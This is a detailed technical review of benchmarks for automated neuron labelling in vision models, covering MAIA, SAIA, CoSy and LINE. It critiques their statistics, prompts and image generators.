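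The artificial neuron returns Grounding DINO's score as its activation, along with a copy of the image with the matching regions highlighted. MAIA also receives an activation and a highlighted image from a real neuron. Rott Shaham and colleagues expanded the highlighted regions slightly to make them look more like those of real neurons.

They made three kinds of neuron:

| The neuron responds to | Number | Example | Activation |
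|---|---|---|---|
| one concept | 45 | stripes | the score for stripes |
| either of two concepts | 24 | a dog or an instrument | the score for whichever is present, or the average if both are |
| one concept in the presence of another | 19 | a dog, if there is a leash | the score for the dog, if the detector also finds a leash |

(These counts come from the published list and add up to 88, although the main text gives 85.)

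The rules for combining concepts are rather artificial. If the detector scores a dog at 0.8 and a guitar at 0.4, a picture containing both has an activation of 0.6, lower than for the dog alone. A real neuron that responds to two things may well respond more strongly when both are present. In the third kind of neuron, the second concept works as a switch, so a barely detectable leash has the same effect as an obvious one.

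The concepts come from MILAN's training data, which consists of human annotations of real neurons. One of the artificial neurons responds to grass in the presence of a dog, much like the real neuron that responds to grass near animals. Rott Shaham and colleagues checked by hand that the detector could consistently find every concept. This makes the known answers more dependable than those for FIND's weakest concept neurons, such as hiking, but limits the test to concepts a detector can find. They point out that Grounding DINO and SAM can't imitate a neuron that detects edges, or one that responds to the radiating pattern shared by bicycle wheels and flower petals.

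### MAIA, MILAN and human experts

MAIA, MILAN and a group of eight interpretability researchers described these neurons. MAIA ran on GPT-4V. MILAN, this time the actual captioning model, worked from each neuron's 15 most activating images in a large collection of web photographs. The researchers had the same tools and instructions as MAIA and labelled a quarter of the neurons.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw the correct label and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched the label better. For the label "tail", for example, they chose between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". Ten workers made each comparison.

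| Comparison | Share of choices for the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA or MILAN | 0.73 |
| MAIA or experts | 0.53 |
| Experts or MILAN | 0.83 |

MAIA's lead over MILAN is too large to be chance, and MILAN had an advantage because the concepts came from its own training annotations. But the comparison doesn't isolate the value of experiments, because MAIA also used a far more capable model.

The near tie between MAIA and the experts is much less certain. The published margins of error are 0.001 or smaller, which is impossible with so few judgements. A quarter of the neurons is about 21, so ten judgements on each make about 210. Even if these were independent, the margin would be about ±0.07. Judgements about the same neuron tend to agree, so the true margin is wider. MAIA could be moderately better or worse than the experts.

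The three results are also somewhat inconsistent with each other. Workers preferred the experts to MILAN by odds of nearly 5 to 1, and MAIA to MILAN by 2.7 to 1. If each labeller had a fixed strength, like a chess rating, workers should have preferred the experts to MAIA about 64% of the time, but they slightly preferred MAIA. One possible reason is that the comparison between MAIA and MILAN covers all the neurons, while those involving the experts cover only a quarter of them.

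This kind of comparison shows which description is closer to the correct label, but both could be poor. Rott Shaham and colleagues also combine all three kinds of neuron in a single figure, so readers cannot tell whether MAIA usually found both concepts when a neuron responded to either of two.

MAIA's instructions may have revealed a few answers. They include five sample labels to illustrate the format, and three of these closely resemble neurons in the test. "Grass surrounding animals" resembles a neuron for grass in the presence of a dog, "wheels on cars" resembles one for a wheel in the presence of a racing car, and a label describing blue sky behind a bridge resembles one for a bridge in the presence of sky. The experts read the same instructions, so the samples didn't favour MAIA over them, and three neurons are too few to explain its lead over MILAN.

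MAIA's scores also depend on the model it runs on. Rott Shaham and colleagues tried LLaVA-Next, an open model, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro in place of GPT-4V. Both sometimes invented results, as Llama-2 had on FIND. After Gemini received the activation for a picture of a dog on grass, it reported an activation of 14.21 for a nonexistent picture of a cat on grass.

MAIA made a different kind of error when it used GPT-4V. After generating a picture that activated a real neuron more strongly than any of the exemplars, it sometimes stopped testing and described only that picture. In one case, it based an overly specific description on a single underwater scene.

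### Later tests with known answers

These scores come from 2023 and 2024 models, and there appears to be no published rerun of FIND or of MAIA's artificial neurons with newer ones. Today's models are much better at running experiments than GPT-4 was, so the old scores are a poor guide to how well a current agent would do. Researchers still use MAIA's design. The agent in *AnyBottle* follows it but runs on vision-language models that researchers can host themselves. The results for GPT-4V and its failed replacements don't show how accurate such an agent is.

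A newer test with known answers uses whole classifiers instead of neurons. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built 130 artificial classifiers, each of which recognises an object but also depends on another visual attribute. For example, one detects vases but gives a lower score if the vase has no flowers in it. Grounding DINO finds the object, and another model checks for the attribute. If the attribute is missing, the classifier lowers its score by an adjustable amount.

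The labeller is told that the classifier detects vases and has to discover that it depends on flowers. This is like labelling one of MAIA's neurons that respond to one concept only when another is present, except that the labeller is given one of the two concepts.

Li and colleagues' agent, SAIA, runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and adds a self-check to MAIA's design. After SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes prompts for ten pictures that should get high scores if the conclusion is right and ten that should get low scores. If the classifier's scores for the two groups are too similar, SAIA reconsiders and runs more experiments. It can repeat this for up to ten rounds, but most runs end after two to four.

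To measure accuracy, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the correct description and two candidates, and asked it to choose the closer one. They compared SAIA with a MAIA-style agent, the best of ten runs of that agent, and a labeller that used only exemplars. When the classifiers depended strongly on the attribute, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description between 59% and 62% of the time, depending on the comparison method. SAIA's lead was smaller when the dependence was weaker.

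This lead is modest. If GPT-4 picks at random whenever two descriptions are equally good, a rate of 60% could mean that SAIA was better on a fifth of the classifiers and tied on the rest. But this comparison is easier to interpret than the earlier one between MAIA and MILAN, because SAIA and the MAIA-style agent used the same tools and language model. The difference can therefore be attributed to the self-check and the extra experiments it triggers.

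#### Two attributes at once

Li and colleagues also built ten classifiers that depend on two attributes. Five need both attributes and five need either one, so a bench detector of the second type gives a full score to any wooden bench and to any bench on a beach. The table shows how many attributes each agent found.

| Type of classifier | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
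| Needs both | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Needs both | MAIA-style | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Needs either | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Needs either | MAIA-style | 0 | 2 | 3 |

These results are suggestive at best, because there were only five classifiers of each type. If the two agents were equally good, a difference as large as four to none would occur about 5% of the time. The difference of one to none is no evidence that SAIA is better on classifiers for which either attribute is enough.

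In three out of four of its failures on the "either" classifiers, SAIA had found neither attribute, which doesn't fit Li and colleagues' suggestion that agents do badly because they stop once they have found one. Their bench example suggests that the problem is SAIA's instruction to summarise what the high-scoring pictures share. When either attribute is enough for a high score, those pictures may share nothing relevant, and the agent can settle on a coincidence. In the example, SAIA concluded that the detector responds most to traditional park benches in natural settings, which is roughly what a wooden bench and a bench on a beach have in common.

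MAIA's instructions contain the same advice, but also a warning that a neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. MAIA could therefore have failed on many of the 24 neurons that respond to either of two concepts and still have achieved its overall score of 0.73 against MILAN.

#### Unlikely answers

About 30 of the 130 classifiers reverse a stereotype about age or gender, such as a tie detector that responds more strongly to ties worn by women. SAIA's descriptions predicted the behaviour of these classifiers less accurately than they did for the stereotypical versions. Li and colleagues think bias in the language model is partly responsible. The image generator that SAIA uses for its experiments has a similar bias, and almost always draws a man when the prompt asks for a person wearing a tie.

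They tested the effect of that bias by changing the prompts so that a fixed share of the generated people were men. The classifier in this test preferred ties on men. SAIA found the right answer at every share they tried, from none to all, but it took more rounds when the generator mostly drew men.

On any benchmark with known answers, an agent that relies partly on what is usual will score better when the correct answers are usual, as most of FIND's concepts are. Cases where the correct answer is surprising are a better test of whether the agent is following the evidence.

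### What the scores imply about real neurons

Schwettmann and colleagues call the abilities that FIND tests "necessary, but not sufficient", and say the ultimate test of a labeller is whether it produces useful insights about real models. MIT's news article makes the stronger claim that the benchmark compares methods in a setting "that translates to real-world performance". None of the experiments on FIND tests that claim.

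A labeller doesn't even need to pass all of FIND to describe real neurons well. GPT-4 often failed to find a concept without help, but usually described it well once it had two relevant words. A labeller with that weakness could still do well on real neurons if a dataset search supplied good exemplars. Failure matters more when the labeller already has good evidence. If it can't recognise climate from "humidity" and "temperature", there is little reason to trust it with a real neuron, whose exemplars will usually be less clear.

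Success on the artificial neurons is weaker evidence, because they are unusually easy to describe. Each was built from a short phrase, so a short phrase is bound to describe it well, but a real neuron may have no such description. The artificial neurons also don't include the edge detectors and abstract patterns that make some real neurons hard to describe.

Another experiment by Rott Shaham and colleagues gives some idea of how much this matters. They gave people a description of a real neuron and four sets of photographs, only one of which activated the neuron strongly, and asked them to pick that set. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The test covered 25 neurons in each of three networks.

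| Network | MILAN's descriptions | MAIA's descriptions | Experts' descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66% | 79% | 85% |
| CLIP | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| DINO | 48% | 67% | 81% |

MAIA beat MILAN in all three networks, as it had on the artificial neurons and in a separate test with generated images. The experts had only tied with MAIA on the artificial neurons, but they scored higher than it in every network. Their lead is within the margin of error for CLIP but clear for DINO. The test on artificial neurons correctly ranked MAIA above MILAN, but it may have understated the gap between MAIA and the experts.

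Li and colleagues tried SAIA on two real models and checked its conclusions on real photographs. These included that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that YOLOv8, a model that detects objects for self-driving cars, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. In all five cases they checked, photographs with the attribute scored higher on average than those without it, as predicted. SAIA could therefore find real dependencies, but its generated images were a poor guide to their strength. For teachers, the difference in score was 0.05 on generated images and 0.02 on photographs. For pedestrians, it was 0.21 on generated images and 0.42 on photographs.

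Evidence from language models is mixed. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, found that descriptions from Delphi, an automated labeller that doesn't run experiments, failed 38% of the time. They built an agent to fix the problems by running experiments, but it scored no better than Delphi. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* reports that an agent improved on descriptions written in one attempt, for units in Google's Gemma 2 models.

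Parkhamchuk and Payne considered two explanations for their result. The agent may not have been good enough, or the scores may have a ceiling that hides any improvement. These are hard to tell apart on real units, which have no known answers. It would help to run the same agent and scores on artificial units, whose correct descriptions are known. If the agent's descriptions were closer to the known answers than Delphi's but scored no higher, the problem would be in the scores.

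## CoSy: testing a description on generated images

Kopf and colleagues presented CoSy (Concept Synthesis) at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. It tests descriptions of real neurons instead of artificial ones. Kopf and colleagues assume that a good description tells a person what kind of input strongly activates the neuron.

If a labeller describes a neuron as "sea lion", CoSy has the image generator Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) make 50 images from the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of sea lion". The network containing the neuron then processes these images and a set of control images, which are validation photographs from the dataset it was trained on. For an ImageNet network, the control images show 1,000 kinds of object. Kopf and colleagues also tested networks that recognise scenes, for which they shortened the opening of the prompt to "photo of" and took the control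 images from Places365, a collection of scene photographs.

Because a convolutional neuron's activation is averaged over the whole image, it depends on how much of the image the concept fills as well as how strongly the neuron responds to it. For example, a neuron with a 7-by-7 grid that returns 5 wherever there is fur and 0 elsewhere would have an activation of about 0.4 if fur covered four squares and about 4 if it covered 40. Close-ups therefore help a correct description of an object, because the object is often small in ordinary photographs.

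### Comparing the two sets of activations

CoSy reports two scores. One is the AUC, which INVERT also uses. Here it is the share of pairs, each made up of one control image and one generated image, in which the generated image has the higher activation:

AUC = (number of pairs with a < b) / (n × m),

where a is the activation on a control image, b is the activation on a generated image, and n and m are the numbers of control and generated images. With 50,000 control images and 50 generated ones, there are 2.5 million pairs.

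MAD, the mean activation difference, compares averages:

MAD = (mean of b − mean of a) / s, where s = √( Σ(a − mean of a)² / (n − 1) ).

The divisor s is the standard deviation of the control activations. A MAD of 2 means that the generated images activate the neuron, on average, two standard deviations more than the control images do.

In a toy example, the control activations are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the generated-image activations are 0.5 and 0.8. Each generated-image activation is higher than three of the four control activations, so the generated image has the higher activation in six of the eight pairs, and the AUC is 6/8 = 0.75. For MAD, the generated images average 0.65 and the control images 0.40, a difference of 0.25. The control activations differ from their mean by −0.3, −0.2, 0 and 0.5. Their squared differences sum to 0.38, so s = √(0.38/3) ≈ 0.36, and MAD is 0.25/s ≈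 0.70.

Other generated activations, with the same four control images, show where the two scores part ways:

| Activations on generated images | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 and 1.1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 3.0 and 5.0 | 1 | 10.1 |
| 0.05 and 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

AUC depends only on the order of the activations. It reaches its maximum once every generated image activates the neuron more than every control image, whether the difference is small or large. AUC reached this maximum so often that Zaigrajew and colleagues used mean activation to guide LINE's search instead. MAD keeps rising as the activations get stronger, but one extreme image can inflate it. In the last row, one of the two generated images activates the neuron less than any control image does, so AUC drops to chance level. MAD is still more than twice as high as in the first row.

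MAD is also hard to compare between networks. For correct descriptions of output neurons, Kopf and colleagues report an average MAD of 6.5 on ResNet18 and 13.1 on ViT-B/16, which has a different design, but almost identical AUCs of 0.98 and 0.99.

Some of the control images may show the described concept. If the toy control image with an activation of 0.9 is a photograph of a sea lion, its high activation is no evidence against "sea lion". Without that image, the AUC would be 1 and MAD would be 2.7. The effect is much smaller with 50,000 control images, but when Kopf and colleagues removed photographs of the correct class, about 50 images per neuron, the average MAD on ViT-B/16 still rose from 13.1 to 14.7. More control images fit a broad description than a narrow one, which is one reason both scores can favour descriptions that are too narrow.

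### Choosing a prompt and a generator

Kopf and colleagues tried five prompts with both SDXL and Stable Cascade, another freely available generator. For each of 50 ImageNet classes and 50 Places365 classes, they generated 50 pictures per prompt and compared them with real photographs of the same class. The numbers below are average CLIP similarities, where 1 means CLIP represents the two images the same way.

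| Prompt | ImageNet: SDXL | ImageNet: Stable Cascade | Places365: SDXL | Places365: Stable Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a … | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| a painting of … | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| photo of … | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| realistic photo of … | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| realistic photo of a close up of … | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The choice of prompt hardly matters, except for the painting prompt, which Kopf and colleagues included as a deliberately poor one. Results for the other prompts differ by at most 0.02, while the standard deviations are 0.08 or 0.09.

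A better reason to prefer SDXL is that its pictures are more varied. With the close-up prompt, its pictures of the same ImageNet class had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.94 for Stable Cascade. SDXL's average was only 0.84 with the plain "photo of" prompt, so the close-up prompt made its pictures noticeably more alike, though slightly more realistic.

A similarity of 0.72 to real photographs is hard to interpret without knowing how similar real photographs of one class are to each other. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, made that comparison for 41 textures, materials and objects, using three newer generators. Real images of the same concept had a CLIP similarity of 0.74 to each other. The similarity between generated and real images was nearly as high, at 0.67–0.71, but generated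 images were much more similar to each other, at 0.86–0.91. The generators produced recognisable pictures of the concepts, but with too little variety.

Generated images can cover a narrow range. In *Diversity and Diffusion*, Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023) trained a classifier entirely on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a predecessor of SDXL. The classifier recognised 98.5% of new generated images but only 23% of real ImageNet photographs. Fifty generated images can therefore be a much weaker test than 50 varied photographs. For example, if SDXL always drew sea lions on rocks, the description "sea lion" would get an excellent score for a neuron that responds to sea lions only on rocks.

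### Checks on output neurons

Kopf and colleagues tested whether networks respond differently to generated pictures than to real photographs. They used output neurons, whose correct descriptions are the class names. For 50 classes in each of four ImageNet networks, they compared the class's neuron on 50 generated pictures and on real photographs of the class. In all four networks, the generated pictures typically activated the neuron slightly more, but the difference was small compared with how much it varied between classes.

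They then scored 50 output neurons in each network twice, once with the correct class name and once with a random one:

| Network | AUC: correct name | AUC: random name | MAD: correct name | MAD: random name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

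Random names scored close to chance, so these output neurons don't respond more to images just because SDXL generated them. If they did, random names would have scored well above 0.5.

The AUCs for random names vary widely around their averages, though, with a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.23. If they roughly follow a bell curve, about one random name in seven would score 0.7 or more. An AUC of 0.7 for a single neuron is therefore weak evidence that its description is right, but an average of 0.7 over 50 neurons would be far above the average for random names.

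Some of the correct names also failed. The average on ResNet18 was 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.09, which would fit two or so of the 50 names doing badly and the rest being nearly perfect. Ambiguous names could cause this. When Marwood and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a "drake", it drew the musician rather than the duck. A classifier was right on 80.8% of real ImageNet photographs but 68.5% of the generated ones. Rewording 105 of the 1,000 class descriptions raised the second figure to 72.2%, so ambiguity explained part of the gap. Single-word descriptions, like those from CLIP-Dissect, are especially prone to this problem because they have no second word to clarify the meaning.

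A random name, such as "coffee mug" for the sea lion neuron, is also easy to detect as wrong. In practice, CoSy has to rank descriptions that are all partly right, such as "seal", "marine mammal" and "sea lion on a beach", and none of these checks tests whether it can. FIND's random distractors have the same weakness.

Finally, Kopf and colleagues checked how much the scores changed with the random seed, the number that determines which pictures a generator produces from a prompt. They generated pictures of six ImageNet classes with ten different seeds and scored the corresponding output neurons in ResNet18 each time. The average AUC was 0.998. "Beer bottle" varied the most, with a standard deviation of 0.004.

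These scores could hardly vary because they were so close to the maximum. The AUC of a mediocre description would be less stable. If its pictures were spread evenly over the range of control activations, a new set of 50 would typically change the AUC by about 0.04. Differences of a few hundredths for a single neuron are therefore unreliable, although averaging over many neurons reduces the problem.

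### Whether hidden neurons respond in the same way

All of these checks use output neurons, which stand for named classes, mostly objects that appear many times in SDXL's training data. Hidden neurons may respond differently to generated images.

Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, studied a layer of 64 hidden neurons in a scene classifier. For each real photograph, SDXL generated a counterpart from a prompt that named the scene and its objects. On average, 42 of the 64 neurons responded less to the generated images. Some neurons also had labels, such as "bathtub". When a neuron's label matched an object in the photograph, the real image produced the higher activation in 66% of 890 comparisons.

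They report a much higher figure, 96%, for photographs that activated a neuron to at least 80% of its maximum. That figure is weak evidence about generated images, since a photograph chosen for its very high activation would activate the neuron more than almost any other picture, real or generated.

Even the 66% may not be entirely due to how the neurons respond to generated images. SDXL may have left out some objects in a long list, and a missing bathtub would lower the activation of a bathtub neuron. The prompt also asked for an "interior" every time, which doesn't suit the snowy mountains and skyscrapers that several neurons responded to. Poor image quality is a less likely explanation, because moderate JPEG compression of the real photographs did not reproduce the full pattern. Sen Sarma and colleagues also found differences with another dataset, network and generator, though the strength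 of the differences varied.

If neurons responded more weakly to generated images, correct descriptions would score lower. In the toy case, if both generated images activated the neuron a quarter less, AUC would fall from 0.75 to 0.63 and MAD from 0.70 to 0.25. A comparison of two labellers could still be fair if every description's score fell by the same amount, but that probably doesn't happen.

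Astolfi and colleagues measured how much the loss may depend on the concept. They calculated the direction in which a concept shifts the activations of a whole layer, once from real images and once from generated ones. The two directions would have a similarity of 1 if both sets of images had the same effect. The average similarity over four networks was between 0.54 and 0.59, depending on the generator. It was between 0.70 and 0.82 for "guitarist", but only between 0.33 and 0.49 for "grass" and between 0.25 and 0.50 for "plastic".

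"Honeycombed" did as well as "guitarist", and "pen" did rather badly, so concepts don't divide neatly into objects that work and textures that fail. These results are for whole layers, and a single neuron could respond normally to generated grass. But the range is wide enough that a labeller could gain or lose points because of the kind of words it uses.

One way to reduce the problem is to compare generated images only with other generated images. *SemanticLens* does this in its own version of the test, which *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes. It generates pictures for every candidate label and calculates

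score = (a − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

where a is the neuron's mean activation on pictures of the chosen label, and the lowest and highest are its mean activations for any candidate. If a neuron responds a quarter less to all generated pictures, the score doesn't change. The drawback is that the best candidate always scores 1, even if it is a poor description. For the neuron that LINE labelled "weightlifting", "pool table" would have scored 1 as long as the list contained nothing better.

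Another useful check would be to score random descriptions on hidden neurons. This doesn't require knowing what the neurons respond to, because a random description should score about 0.5 on average regardless. A higher average would mean that the neurons respond to something generated images have in common, such as studio lighting or a blurred background.

The choice of generator can also favour a labeller that uses the same one, as LINE and CoSy both use SDXL. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE to a newer generator, FLUX, and kept SDXL for the scoring, LINE's average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93. The two versions scored about equally on a separate test that uses only real photographs, so the drop probably came from no longer sharing CoSy's generator. The effect is small, but it could account for a lead of 0.02 over another labeller.

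### Descriptions that are hard to draw

Some descriptions give an image generator very little guidance. MILAN described some neurons as "white areas", "similar patterns" or "nothing". Its average AUCs on hidden neurons were often close to chance, and Kopf and colleagues think an important reason was probably that SDXL has difficulty with such phrases.

The CoSy paper answers the objection that this is unfair to MILAN by arguing that a description should be understandable to people, so one that is too abstract to draw may also be a poor description. For concepts that are merely missing from a generator's training data, it suggests checking that data or using a more specialised generator.

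The reply is convincing for "nothing" and "similar patterns", which would hardly help a person predict what activates the neuron. It is less convincing for "white areas". Anyone could sort photographs by how much white they contain, but a prompt for a close-up of white areas doesn't specify an object. SDXL might generate a wall, snow or a sheet of paper, and the neuron could respond differently to each.

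Even when a neuron responds to something simple, its description can also score low because the description is wrong. Kopf and colleagues show examples from an early layer of ResNet18, where synthetic images that strongly activate the neurons consist of low-level patterns. The labellers mostly gave these neurons much more complex descriptions, so the low scores were due to the labellers and not only the generator.

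Some neurons may be impossible to describe accurately in words. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that neurons can respond to specific graphical patterns that have no verbal equivalent. A low CoSy score for such a neuron would be a good reason not to rely on the description, but it would not show that another labeller could do better.

Newer generators have some of the same difficulties. *Diff-Aid* (2026) presents a method for making FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 follow prompts more closely. Even with this method, the models still failed on some prompts, including ones that involved counting, spatial relations, abstract descriptions, and rare or ambiguous terms such as "yarrow" and "hot dog". Spatial relations matter for a neuron description like "grass near animals".

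Image generators can fail to draw an abstract phrase even when it describes something real. For the weightlifting neuron, LINE's language model generated the candidate label "weighted axis", referring to the weights attached to the central bar of dumbbells and barbells. SDXL failed to draw it, and the phrase scored 0.16, compared with 1.46 for "weightlifting". Zaigrajew and colleagues note that such failures are easy to spot by looking at the images. For CoSy, this would mean checking the images behind unusually low scores before blaming the labeller.

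High scores can mislead too, because generators add things that aren't in the prompt. Images generated from the prompt "cow", for example, will often show the cow in a field. The description "cow" would then score highly for a neuron that responds to grass near animals, although a cow in a barn might not activate it. Checking for badly drawn images would not reveal this error, because the images look fine. Detecting it would require images of cows indoors, which CoSy's prompt doesn't specify.

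Real photographs can partly check for both kinds of error. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses CoSy-style scores and adds a test on a separate set of real images. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, estimates how well each image matches the description, and the score is high if the neuron's activation rises with that estimate. A set with enough cows in barns would lower the score for "cow". This test can fail too, because it depends on accurate estimates from SigLIP instead of accurate images from a generator, but the two tests are unlikely to fail on exactly the same descriptions.

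### What the test costs

Kopf and colleagues generated 50 pictures for each of three descriptions in about 12 minutes, using three Tesla V100S graphics processors. At that rate, testing three labellers on 50 neurons would take around ten hours. Testing one labeller on all 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50 would take nearly six days, if every description were different.

Generating the images takes nearly all of this time. In LINE, it took 88% of the running time, while measuring the activations took less than 1%. Generation has become faster. Astolfi and colleagues made 200 images of a concept in five to ten minutes with FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.5 on a single consumer graphics card. That is at most three seconds per image, compared with about 14 for Kopf and colleagues.

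CoSy's code saves further time by reusing pictures when a description repeats. But Zaigrajew and colleagues found that the code doesn't reset the random seed between descriptions, so the pictures for one description depend on which descriptions came before it. Running the same descriptions in a different order can therefore change their scores. LINE avoids this by using fixed seeds for each concept, and CoSy could do the same without extra computation.

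## What labellers scored on generated images

In 2024, Kopf and colleagues used CoSy to compare MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on six networks. In each network they took 50 random neurons from the second-to-last layer, which feeds directly into the output neurons, and scored every labeller's descriptions. Four of the networks had learned from ImageNet and two from the scene photographs in Places365. These were the average AUCs:

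| Network | Training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | INVERT's lead over CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.00 ± 0.02 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.11 ± 0.04 |
| DINO | ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 | −0.22 ± 0.04 |
| DenseNet161 | Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.03 ± 0.04 |
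| ResNet50 | Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.02 ± 0.02 |

### Which gaps are larger than chance

The margins in the last column are standard errors, which indicate how much a gap would typically change with a different random set of neurons. The paper prints only standard deviations, which measure how much scores vary from neuron to neuron, but the standard error follows from them:

standard error of a gap = √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n),

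where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two labellers' scores and n is the number of neurons. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, the standard deviations are 0.08 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.06 for INVERT, which gives √(0.08²/50 + 0.06²/50) ≈ 0.014. INVERT's lead of 0.01 is smaller than that, so another 50 neurons could easily reverse it. If two labellers were equally good, a gap of two standard errors or more would appear only about 5% of the time.

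By that standard, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT differ on two networks. INVERT leads by about three standard errors on ViT-B/16, and CLIP-Dissect leads by more than five on DINO. They are tied on the four convolutional networks. MILAN scores lower than both on every network by the same standard. It comes closest to another labeller on DINO, where it trails INVERT by nearly three standard errors. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, it trails CLIP-Dissect by about 15.

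The formula treats the two sets of scores as independent. If both labellers described the same neurons and found the same ones difficult, the true standard errors would be somewhat smaller. Comparing the scores neuron by neuron would account for this.

The test may also have favoured INVERT, as Kopf and colleagues warn, because INVERT picks the label with the highest AUC on labelled photographs and CoSy then measures AUC on generated images. MAD is a partial check, because none of the three labellers optimises it. Averaged over the four convolutional networks, INVERT leads by 0.015 on AUC, while CLIP-Dissect leads by 0.37 on MAD. This pattern would be expected if INVERT benefited from the choice of score, but both leads are below two standard errors. On ViT-B/16, INVERT also led on MAD, by 1.67 to 1.29, so its lead there doesn't depend entirely on AUC.

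INVERT's vocabulary may partly explain its poor result on DINO. INVERT could only use the dataset's labels, and DINO learned from images without any labels. CLIP-Dissect could also choose from 20,000 common words.

### Why MILAN and FALCON scored near chance

MILAN's scores on ResNet50 with ImageNet look like those of random descriptions. They average 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.23, much like the scores of random class names in CoSy's checks on output neurons. MILAN's averages on ViT-B/16 and DenseNet161 are also within two standard errors of 0.5.

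MILAN probably scores poorly on CoSy partly because SDXL has difficulty with labels such as "white areas" and "nothing". The result therefore reflects both descriptions that are wrong and descriptions that are too vague to draw.

Kopf and colleagues also compared layers of ResNet18, using 50 neurons from each of its four main blocks and from the output layer. Every labeller scored lower on earlier layers, and the drop was clearer in MAD than in AUC. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT stayed well above chance, while MILAN and FALCON were close to it, with AUCs around 0.5.

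Kopf and colleagues tested FALCON without its usual filters, which limit it to neurons that enough images activate strongly and whose images closely resemble each other. Only 27 neurons in the ResNet18 blocks passed both filters, too few for a random sample of 50 per layer. FALCON would therefore normally have left most of the neurons it failed on unlabelled. But when all the labellers were scored on just those 27 neurons, FALCON still had lower MADs than CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. Switching off the filters doesn't seem to fully explain FALCON's poor result, although 27 neurons are not many.

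### How LINE searches for a label

The highest CoSy scores so far belong to LINE, the labeller by Zaigrajew and colleagues that generates images of each candidate concept with SDXL and measures the neuron's activation on them. LINE first runs 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes through the network. It puts the five classes that activate the neuron most on a scoreboard, along with five random classes, and scores each using five SDXL images so that the scores are comparable with those of later candidates. In each of the next ten rounds, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model from Meta, proposes a new concept based on the scoreboard, and LINE adds the concept and its score to the board.

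For the weightlifting neuron, the highest-scoring starting concepts were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). Llama first tried "flat surface" as a feature common to these objects, but it scored only 0.11. In the third round, Llama combined the tabletop and the weights into "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. All later concepts scored much lower, including "iron" (0.23), "weight bar" (0.64) and the final attempt at a general label, "table-based exercise" (0.66).

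The same record shows two weaknesses. In three of the ten rounds, Llama proposed a concept already on the scoreboard, although its instructions forbid repeats. It also kept returning to gym equipment after "weightlifting" did well and never investigated why a pool table activated the neuron so strongly. The neuron may respond to two separate things, and the final label covers only one of them.

On average, LINE took the final label from Llama's proposals for a quarter of the neurons and from its initial set of ImageNet class names for the rest.

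Zaigrajew and colleagues scored LINE and three other labellers on 100 neurons in each of six networks. DINOv3 is newer and larger than the DINO network in the 2024 comparison.

| Network | Training images | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
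| DINOv3 | LVD-1689M (not public) | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| ResNet18 | Places365 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50 | Places365 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

LINE's lead is too consistent to be due to chance. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, it is about five standard errors ahead of both CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. Zaigrajew and colleagues also compared the scores neuron by neuron, and all but one of the 36 comparisons on AUC and MAD were significant at the 5% level. The exception was MAD against CLIP-Dissect on ResNet18 with Places365. The other three labellers are statistically tied on ResNet50 with ImageNet, where their scores differ by 0.01 to 0.03, at most about one standard error.

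Describe-and-Dissect's scores on ViT-B/16 and DINOv3 are unreliable because a bug in its code affects how it crops images for networks of this type. Zaigrajew and colleagues, who found the bug, report the scores with a warning. They doubt that fixing it would close the gap, given the method's results on the other four networks.

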